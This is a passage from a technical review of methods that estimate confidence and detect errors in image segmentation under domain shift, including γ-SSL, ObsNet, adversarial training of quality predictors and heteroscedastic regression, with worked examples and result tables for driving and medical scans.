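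After initial training on source labels, each training step on target images works as follows:

1. **Make two views.** Take a target image, enlarge a crop of it to make a second view, and change the colours of both.
2. **Compare the predictions.** Segment both views and match up their pixels. A pixel is consistent if it gets the same class in both.
3. **Set γ.** If 70% of pixels are consistent, choose γ so that the 70% of pixels most similar to their prototypes count as certain. These needn't be the same pixels as the consistent ones.
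4. **Train only the certain pixels to agree.** The consistency loss is the average cross-entropy between the two views' class probabilities over the certain pixels:

   L_c = Σ mᵢ H(pᵢ′, pᵢ) / Σ mᵢ

   Here mᵢ is 1 if pixel i is certain and 0 if it isn't, and H is the cross-entropy.

Step 4 leaves the features of uncertain pixels where they are and pulls those of certain pixels towards their prototypes. This widens the gap between the two groups, which makes similarity to the prototypes a better confidence score for the next step. Training on labelled source images continues at the same time.

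The share of pixels marked as certain can therefore drop when the target images are difficult, whereas ConDA's discriminator would penalise a confidence map with unusually large uncertain areas.

### How well γ-SSL found errors

Williams and colleagues used Cityscapes as the source and collected driving images from London, the New Forest in southern England and the Scottish Highlands as targets. They labelled over 700 images for testing. A network trained only on Cityscapes classified 57.1% of pixels correctly in London, 53.8% in the New Forest and 39.4% in Scotland. The test images contain objects outside the Cityscapes classes, such as horses and lochs, as well as familiar classes that look different. Any label the network gives to an object outside those classes counts as an error.

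The next table gives AUROC for detecting wrong pixels. The methods above γ-SSL include baselines and versions of γ-SSL with parts removed.

| Method | Unlabelled target images used | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP with temperature scaling | No | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | No | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | No | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.735 |
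| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | No | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
| Prototypes without consistency training | No | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| Consistency training on source images | No | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| Consistency training on all target pixels | Yes | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| γ-SSL | Yes | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| γ-SSL, trained on London first | Yes | – | 0.880 | 0.859 |

In London, γ-SSL beat the best baseline by 0.14. In the ablations, this gain depended on both the target images and the selection of certain pixels. Consistency training on all target pixels was hardly better than using the prototypes without it. In Scotland, the hardest domain, γ-SSL had only a modest advantage until the researchers trained it on unlabelled London images first. This extra stage raised AUROC from 0.776 to 0.859, which is the paper's headline relative gain of 10.7%. The higher score is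 0.124 above the best baseline from outside the method, a relative gain of 17%.

The other measures qualify these results. Williams and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, with correct pixels as the positives. In Scotland, γ-SSL scored 0.726, slightly below Monte Carlo dropout's 0.744, but it scored 0.887 after the London stage. They also measured how many pixels were safe, meaning either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. In the New Forest, 79.6% of pixels were safe with γ-SSL at its best threshold, compared with 74.8% with dropout. But only 48.3% of all pixels were right and certain with γ-SSL, compared with 62.5% with dropout. A robot using γ-SSL would have been misled less often but would have had usable predictions for less of the scene.

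Many of the accepted pixels were still wrong. Based on the reported shares, about 13% of accepted pixels in London were wrong at that best threshold, compared with 30% of all pixels. In Scotland, without the London stage, the same calculation gives an error rate of 30% for accepted pixels, compared with 57% for all pixels. These thresholds maximised the share of safe pixels, so a more cautious user could accept fewer pixels and get fewer errors.

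Training produces γ, so the researchers could set a threshold without target labels. This threshold worked almost as well as one chosen with 20 labelled target images. Thresholds transferred between the three British domains also worked almost as well as the best threshold for each domain. The risk still differed between domains, however. With the same threshold, the London model's F₀.₅ score, which combines precision and recall with more weight on precision, fell from 0.893 in London to 0.784 in Scotland.

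More varied labelled source images can remove much of the need for adaptation. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with BDD, a larger and more varied set of driving images, as the source. The AUROC of a ten-network ensemble in Scotland rose from 0.608 to 0.866, above the 0.855 of γ-SSL with the London stage. The ensemble needs much more computation, however, and processes about 17 images a second on their graphics processor, compared with 183 for γ-SSL.

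None of the baselines was a learned confidence network such as ConfidNet or ConDA, and none had access to target images. Each method was also scored on its own segmentation errors. The results therefore support learning from consistency on target images, but they don't show whether this finds errors better than ConDA does.

### When predictions are consistent but wrong

Cropping an image and changing its colours doesn't help a network recognise a horse if it wasn't trained to recognise horses. If the network labels the horse as a car in both views, the wrong prediction counts as evidence of accuracy because it is consistent.

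Suppose a batch has 1,000 pixels, 700 right and 300 wrong. If 670 of the right pixels and 130 of the wrong ones are consistent, γ-SSL will treat 800 pixels as certain. Since only 700 are right, at least 100 of those 800 (12.5%) must be wrong, even with a perfect ranking. The consistency loss then pulls those 100 closer to the wrong prototypes, which can make them harder to detect in later steps.

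In the extreme case, the network can satisfy the consistency loss by assigning all target pixels to the same few classes. Williams and colleagues use three safeguards against this. One loss spreads the target features apart, and another keeps the class prototypes apart. The third safeguard is to pass the two views through different final layers, one a standard segmentation head and the other a comparison with the prototypes.

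The collapse onto the road class described earlier happened when both views used the same kind of final layer. With two standard heads, AUROC in London was 0.851, higher than any baseline, but at the best threshold only 25.3% of pixels were both correct and certain, compared with 62.5% for the full method. Without the two spreading losses, the features didn't collapse completely, but AUROC fell to 0.815. These safeguards stop the whole network from settling on a trivial answer, but they can't correct a stable mistake about one kind of object, because neither the source labels nor the two views contain evidence against it.

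Different alterations might expose some of these mistakes. If the network labels a horse as a car only because of the road around it, a tight crop could change the prediction. But an alteration that is too strong can make correct predictions inconsistent and lead the network to flag them.

### More recent measurements of error detection

*Harmonizing Generalization and Specialization* (2025) uses uncertainty to select pseudo-labels for semi-supervised training on medical scans, much as ConDA uses confidence. The paper also tests how well that uncertainty identifies voxel errors, using AUROC and risk-coverage curves. AUROC was lower on ImageTBAD, a set of CT scans of torn aortas, which the paper links to domain shift and complex anatomy. The method calculates uncertainty from entropy, without a separate confidence network. Semi-supervised training also usually includes some labelled scans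 from the same dataset as the unlabelled ones, which makes the task easier than adapting to a target with no labels.

A claim that adaptation repaired a confidence map needs a comparison with the unadapted map, which may still partly work. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to images and measured how the masks and the uncertainty changed.

| Distortion | Dice score | AUROC for detecting errors |
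|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 |

Mild distortion caused nearly all of the decline in the confidence map's ranking of pixels, although the masks kept getting worse as distortion increased. An adapted map with an AUROC of 0.65 on the strongly distorted images would therefore have been no better than the unadapted one. The paper suggests flagging whole images instead of pixels once AUROC falls below about 0.70.

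*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) also aims to keep uncertainty correlated with errors, but it uses no target images in training. It tests on 23 target domains.

None of these three papers tests ConDA's central assumption. A direct test would keep one segmentation network fixed and compare MCP, plain ConfidNet and ConDA on labelled target images held out from training. Grouping those images by error rate would show whether alignment raises confidence most where the segmentation is worst.

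## Can a confidence network be prepared for domains it has never seen?

ConDA and γ-SSL can't prepare a confidence map for a scanner a hospital hasn't bought yet, because no scans from it exist. Any preparation has to use labelled source images, which researchers can alter so that the segmentation network makes mistakes on them. They can then train the confidence network on the results. Since the correct labels are known, every altered image comes with a true error map and a true Dice score. The hard part is choosing alterations that also teach the network something about real shifts.

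### Inducing errors in street scenes

Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (*Triggering Failures*, 2021) induced errors to train ObsNet, a separate network that estimates the probability that each pixel is wrong. ObsNet takes in the image and features from several intermediate layers of the segmentation network, whereas ConfidNet uses only the last features. ObsNet has the same architecture as the segmentation network and starts from a copy of its weights, while the segmentation network stays frozen. It trains on right-or-wrong labels with binary cross-entropy, and errors count two or three times as much as correct pixels because they are rarer.

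To produce more errors, the researchers altered the source images with local adversarial attacks:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL) · Ω

Here L is the segmentation loss, and its gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase that loss. The attack moves each value by a small step ε in the direction that increases the loss, but only inside a random shape Ω, which imitates an unknown object. Small steps are enough because their effects add up. If a pixel's loss depends on 10,000 nearby values, each with a gradient of about 0.01, then moving each value by 0.02 raises the loss by roughly 2. This cuts the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.12.

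Besnier and colleagues tested ObsNet mainly on new objects. They pasted an animal into each of 233 test images from CamVid. They also used StreetHazards and BDD Anomaly, a set of real driving images with motorcycles and trains removed from training. The segmentation network was a version of SegNet. The table gives AUROC in percent. The values for CamVid images without added animals come from the supplement to *Triggering Failures* (2021).

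| Method | CamVid | CamVid with animals | StreetHazards | BDD Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 84.4 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| ConfidNet | 88.6 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 81.9 |
| Ensemble of three, entropy | 88.1 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5 | 90.1 | 92.2 | 82.6 |
| ObsNet without attacks | – | 89.1 | 89.7 | 81.7 |
| ObsNet with attacks | 90.3 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 82.8 |

ObsNet with attacks had the highest AUROC on all four test sets, but it beat Monte Carlo dropout by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on the three with new objects, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. Its speed advantage is clearer, since it was 21 times faster than dropout with 50 passes, although it still needs about twice the computation of segmentation alone.

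Adding animals lowered ConfidNet's AUROC by 3.5 points but didn't lower ObsNet's. The attacks explain only part of that difference, because ObsNet is also a larger network. On the images with animals, a smaller observer modelled on ConfidNet reached an AUROC of 85.3%. The full-sized ObsNet reached 89.1% without attacks, and the attacks added only 1.8 points. The attacks had the larger effect on the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. The larger network lowered that rate from 60.3% to 54.2%, and the attacks lowered it further to 44.6%.

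The shape of the attacked region also mattered. Attacking every pixel lowered the false-positive rate by only one point, and attacking scattered pixels raised it to 61.1%. A likely reason is that neither region resembles an object.

The induced errors may also have helped make up for the shortage of errors to train on. When the researchers replaced SegNet with the more accurate DeepLab v3+ on BDD Anomaly, ConfidNet fell below MCP (80.9% against 81.4%), while ObsNet reached 83.0%. They attribute ConfidNet's result to its having fewer errors to learn from.

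Freezing the segmentation network and training only the observer on the attacked images preserves segmentation accuracy. Training the segmentation network on those images would be simpler, but doing so lowered its mean intersection over union on CamVid from 49.6% to 41.6%.

An observer could learn to recognise the distinctive pattern of small changes in attacked regions instead of the signs of an error, because those regions are mostly segmented wrongly. ObsNet detected attacks well, with an AUROC of 91.4% on images with attacked squares. Its results on pasted animals show that it didn't rely on the pattern alone, but a later comparison suggests that training on attacks helps little with detecting new objects in particular. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* trained ObsNet with a different segmentation network and counted only the pixels of unfamiliar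 objects as positives.

| ObsNet training | StreetHazards: average precision | StreetHazards: false-positive rate | BDD Anomaly: average precision | BDD Anomaly: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 10.58% | 16.74% | 1.01% | 19.50% |
| With local attacks | 10.91% | 15.78% | 1.71% | 21.71% |
| With generated outliers | 15.60% | 14.81% | 5.53% | 14.51% |

The attacks barely raised average precision and increased the false-positive rate on BDD Anomaly. Generated images with outliers helped more on every measure. Realistic new content therefore seems to prepare a network for new objects better than small changes to pixel values do. None of these tests isolates a change in weather or camera.

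### Finding what the confidence network gets wrong

*Adversarial Perturbations Improve Generalization of Confidence Prediction in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lennartz and Schultz, 2026) uses adversarial attacks to prepare a confidence network for new scanners. The network predicts a single score for the whole mask, either Dice or surface Dice, not a confidence map. This is a form of quality regression. In Zenk and colleagues' benchmark, quality regression was inconsistent at ranking masks on scans from new institutions.

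ObsNet's attacks follow the gradient of the segmentation network's loss, so they look for changes that cause errors. Lennartz and Schultz instead follow the gradient of the predicted score, which finds changes that the confidence network expects to cause errors. Training repeats the following steps:

1. **Predict the score.** A trained U-Net, whose weights are frozen, processes a source scan. The confidence network takes the features from its penultimate layer and predicts the Dice score, ŝ.
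2. **Alter the scan.** The gradient of ŝ with respect to the scan shows which changes would lower the prediction fastest. The researchers scale these changes so that the prediction falls by a chosen average amount, Δs. For a small step of size t against the gradient, the fall is about t‖∇ₓŝ‖².
3. **Check the actual effect.** The U-Net segments the altered scan, and comparing the new mask with the expert's gives its true Dice score.
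4. **Correct the prediction.** The confidence network trains on the altered scan with the true score as its target. The next alterations use the updated network.

Early in training, the alterations hardly affected the segmentation. The confidence network predicted that the masks would be much worse, but the U-Net still produced good ones. The confidence network had learned cues that correlated with mask quality in the source scans but had little effect on it.

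Suppose mask quality equals a, the contrast at an organ's edge, and does not depend on b, the overall brightness. If a and b are always equal in the source scans, a confidence network that computes ŝ = 0.2a + 0.8b predicts mask quality perfectly on every source scan, even though it relies mostly on brightness.

For a scan with a = b = 0.9, the gradient is (0.2, 0.8), so an attack that lowers the prediction by 0.2 mainly changes brightness. It moves a to 0.84 and b to 0.66, which lowers the prediction to 0.70, but the true quality is still 0.84. The only weighting of the two features that fits both this altered scan and the source scans is ŝ = a, so a single altered scan corrects the network in this simple case. A real network has many cues like brightness, and removing one can leave others in place, so the attacks have to continue throughout training.

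The correction helps with two kinds of error on a new scanner. If the scanner lowers only brightness by 0.3, the original network's prediction falls by 0.24, and good masks go to review unnecessarily. If it lowers only edge contrast by 0.3, quality falls by 0.30 but the prediction falls by just 0.06, so bad masks pass without review.

### Results on heart and prostate scans

Lennartz and Schultz tested the method on two MRI collections, the heart scans of M&Ms-2 and a set of prostate scans. Each collection includes scans from several kinds of device, and the U-Net became much less accurate on some of the unfamiliar devices. Compared with ordinary training of the same confidence network, adversarial training improved all three measures on out-of-distribution scans. Predicted scores correlated better with the true ones, and the excess AURC and mean absolute error fell.

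The lower absolute error matters to anyone who wants to accept masks above a fixed Dice score, because ensemble agreement usually overestimates Dice on new domains.

The comparison with ensemble agreement was closer. A poster by Lennartz and Schultz reports that their method matched or beat agreement in several domains, and that in ongoing work a better predictor architecture beats agreement more clearly. It also reports that agreement takes up to three orders of magnitude more computation. A ratio that large makes sense only if it covers just the computation beyond the original segmentation, which is very small for a confidence network that reuses the U-Net's features.

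Adversarial training didn't completely remove the mismatch in one example from the poster. After training, an alteration lowered the predicted score from 0.92 to 0.70, while the true score fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Unlike alterations early in training, this one did real damage, but the predicted score still fell more than twice as far as the true score.

The method also can't test features that the confidence network ignores, because the gradient of the predicted score is zero for those features and the attacks never change them. For example, a receiver coil that appears in no source scan might brighten part of the image and ruin the mask. A confidence network that ignores this brightness would still give a high score. Attacks on the segmentation network, as in ObsNet, could find the problem because they search for changes that damage the mask. Combining both kinds of attack would cover more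 cases, though neither is certain to produce anything that looks like a coil.

### Predicting the uncertainty of the score

A confidence network can predict a Dice score of 0.85 for two scans even when one prediction is much more certain than the other. In *Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation Under Domain Shift with Heteroscedastic Regression*, Lennartz and Schultz (2026) therefore predict two numbers for each mask as a whole, an expected score μ and the standard deviation σ of the error in that prediction. "Heteroscedastic" means that σ can differ from scan to scan.

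The usual loss for this kind of regression assumes that the true score s is normally distributed around μ. Leaving out a constant, the negative log-likelihood is

L = (s − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ. On its own, it would reward the network for making σ as large as possible, which the second term prevents. The table shows the loss for two actual errors and two values of σ.

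| Actual error | Loss with σ = 0.02 | Loss with σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.79 | −2.30 |
| 0.10 | 8.59 | −1.80 |

A small σ reduces the loss when μ is close to the actual Dice score, but greatly increases it when μ is far off. For scans that the network cannot distinguish, the loss is lowest when μ is their average score and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. The network can therefore learn σ from ordinary Dice scores, without uncertainty labels.

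Suppose a hospital accepts a mask only if there is at least a 95% chance that its Dice score is 0.80 or higher.

| | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted Dice, μ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Distance above 0.80, in standard deviations | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Dice is at least 0.80 | 99.4% | 69% |
| Decision | Accept | Review |

A rule that used only the predicted score would accept both masks, but about 31 of every 100 masks like the second would fall below the limit, compared with fewer than one in 100 like the first. The 69% is approximate because a normal distribution with these values puts about 7% of its probability on impossible Dice scores above 1.

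The hospital can change the required quality and the required certainty separately. If it needed a Dice score of only 0.70, the second scan's mask would have a 93% chance of meeting the limit. The mask would still fail the 95% rule but pass a 90% one.

These probabilities are accurate only if σ is, and the network also learns σ from source scans. Suppose it predicts a score of 0.85 with σ = 0.02 for masks from a new scanner, but their true scores vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 31% of these masks will miss the limit, rather than the 0.6% calculated from σ. Lennartz and Schultz combine the regression with their adversarial training to help it generalise. Altered scans on which the prediction is badly wrong should train the network to raise σ as well as correct μ.

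The combined approach reportedly filters out poor masks more reliably than ensemble agreement, and keeps many more good masks than predictive entropy or anomaly detection. However, a method can catch more poor masks simply by rejecting more masks of every kind, so the comparison with ensemble agreement is convincing only if both methods keep a similar number of good masks.

### Testing whether unusual features affect the mask

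A system can also use feature distance to look for bad masks without learning from examples of good and bad ones, but a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a bad mask. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) found that these distances rose with the strength of artificial distortions, and that larger distances went with worse masks. This pattern didn't hold for scans from other datasets or of patients with other diagnoses, many of which had adequate masks but still received high uncertainty.

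*Segmentation Distortion* (Lennartz and Schultz, 2023) instead measures whether the unusual features change the segmentation. An autoencoder trained to reproduce the U-Net's features moves the features of a new scan closer to those seen in training, and the rest of the U-Net makes a second mask from the corrected features. Segmentation distortion is how much this correction changes the segmentation, and a large change counts as low confidence in the original mask as a whole.

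Suppose two scans have equally unusual features. In the first, the unusual features describe background texture, which the later layers ignore, so correcting them doesn't change the mask. In the second, they describe the edge of the heart, so correcting them moves the outline. Feature distance is the same for both scans, but distortion is high only for the second. In the researchers' experiments, distortion correlated much more strongly with segmentation errors than feature distances did. It also measured uncertainty under domain shift better than the entropy of a single U-Net or of an ensemble.

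*Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) applies a similar test without an autoencoder. At all five levels of the U-Net's encoder, it replaces the mean and standard deviation of each feature in a new scan with those from several source training scans. If a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the new scan, and 3 and 1 in a source scan, a value of 7 becomes 4, one standard deviation above the mean in both scans. The same decoder then produces new masks, and the cases whose masks change most go to review first.

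Neither method needs Dice scores for training, so a shortage of bad masks doesn't affect them. But their output isn't an estimate of Dice, and choosing a threshold still requires labelled scans. They can also miss errors caused by feature collapse, because the correction has nothing to change if the features already look normal. Adversarial training of a quality predictor has the same limitation when that predictor uses only the U-Net's features.

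### What carries over to a confidence map

A good whole-mask score doesn't guarantee a good map, as QCResUNet's external tests showed. A Dice score of 0.81 could come from a thin error around the entire outline or from one missing piece, so training on Dice scores alone doesn't teach a network to locate the error.

The repeated attacks of Lennartz and Schultz could be adapted to per-pixel confidence. An attack would lower the average predicted confidence inside a random region, and the segmentation network would label the altered image. The confidence network would then train on the resulting error map, which would correct it wherever it had predicted an error that didn't occur. This would combine ObsNet's local regions with attacks on the confidence network, but the published results of Lennartz and Schultz are for whole masks and don't show whether it would work.

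Predicting a standard deviation for each pixel is useful only with the right training target. If the target is simply right or wrong, the predicted chance of an error, q, already determines the variance, q(1 − q), so a second output adds nothing. It can add information when the target is true class probability (TCP). Suppose one group of similar-looking pixels all have a TCP of 0.55, and another group averages 0.55 because some pixels have 0.95 and the rest 0.05. Every pixel in the first group is right, since a TCP above one half guarantees it, while about 44% of the second group are wrong. Only the standard deviation distinguishes the groups, at 0 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

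*A Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Model for Decoupling Sources of MRI Image Quality* (2020) simulated several kinds of artefact in 272 brain scans that had no visible artefacts, and trained networks to segment grey matter and predict a variance for each voxel. The networks produced a separate uncertainty map for each kind of artefact and another for the segmentation task itself, so a user could see where in the scan a quality problem lay and how it affected the segmentation. The researchers also applied the model to real scans that experts had rated as poor. Such training prepares a network mainly for the kinds of artefact that were simulated.

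The uncertainty of a whole mask depends on how voxel errors are correlated, as well as on the variance of each voxel. Suppose a structure has 10,000 voxels, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation of the total volume is only 30 voxels if the errors are independent, but about 950 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1. A hospital that needs both a confidence map and an acceptance rule for whole masks would therefore do better to learn or calibrate them separately.

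More recent methods use perturbations to score single pixels directly. QUAM-SM, presented by Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues in 2026, searches for adversarial changes that could flip a pixel's label and marks pixels with fragile predictions as uncertain. But fragility is an imperfect sign of error, because a correct pixel on a faint boundary may flip easily and a confidently labelled false mass may not flip at all. Besnier and colleagues had rejected attacks at test time partly because these can require a separate search for each pixel, and ObsNet runs its attacks only during training.

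*SegWithU*, also from 2026, avoids repeated passes by adding a small uncertainty head to a frozen segmentation network. The head estimates how sensitive the features are to perturbations and produces two maps, one for calibrating probabilities and one for ranking errors. The method compared well with other single-pass methods on scans of hearts, brain tumours and livers, but good results on several organs aren't in themselves evidence that it would work on an unfamiliar scanner.

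For street scenes, *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) trains a network to handle changed appearance and new objects together. An earlier method, RPL, gave high uncertainty to both, so an ordinary road in unfamiliar conditions could get as high an uncertainty as an animal standing on it. The new method gave higher uncertainty to unknown objects and lower uncertainty to changes in appearance, and it segmented the familiar classes better. For error detection, low uncertainty on a road whose appearance has changed is right only if the network still labels the road correctly, and a test that counts only unknown objects as positives can't show whether it does.
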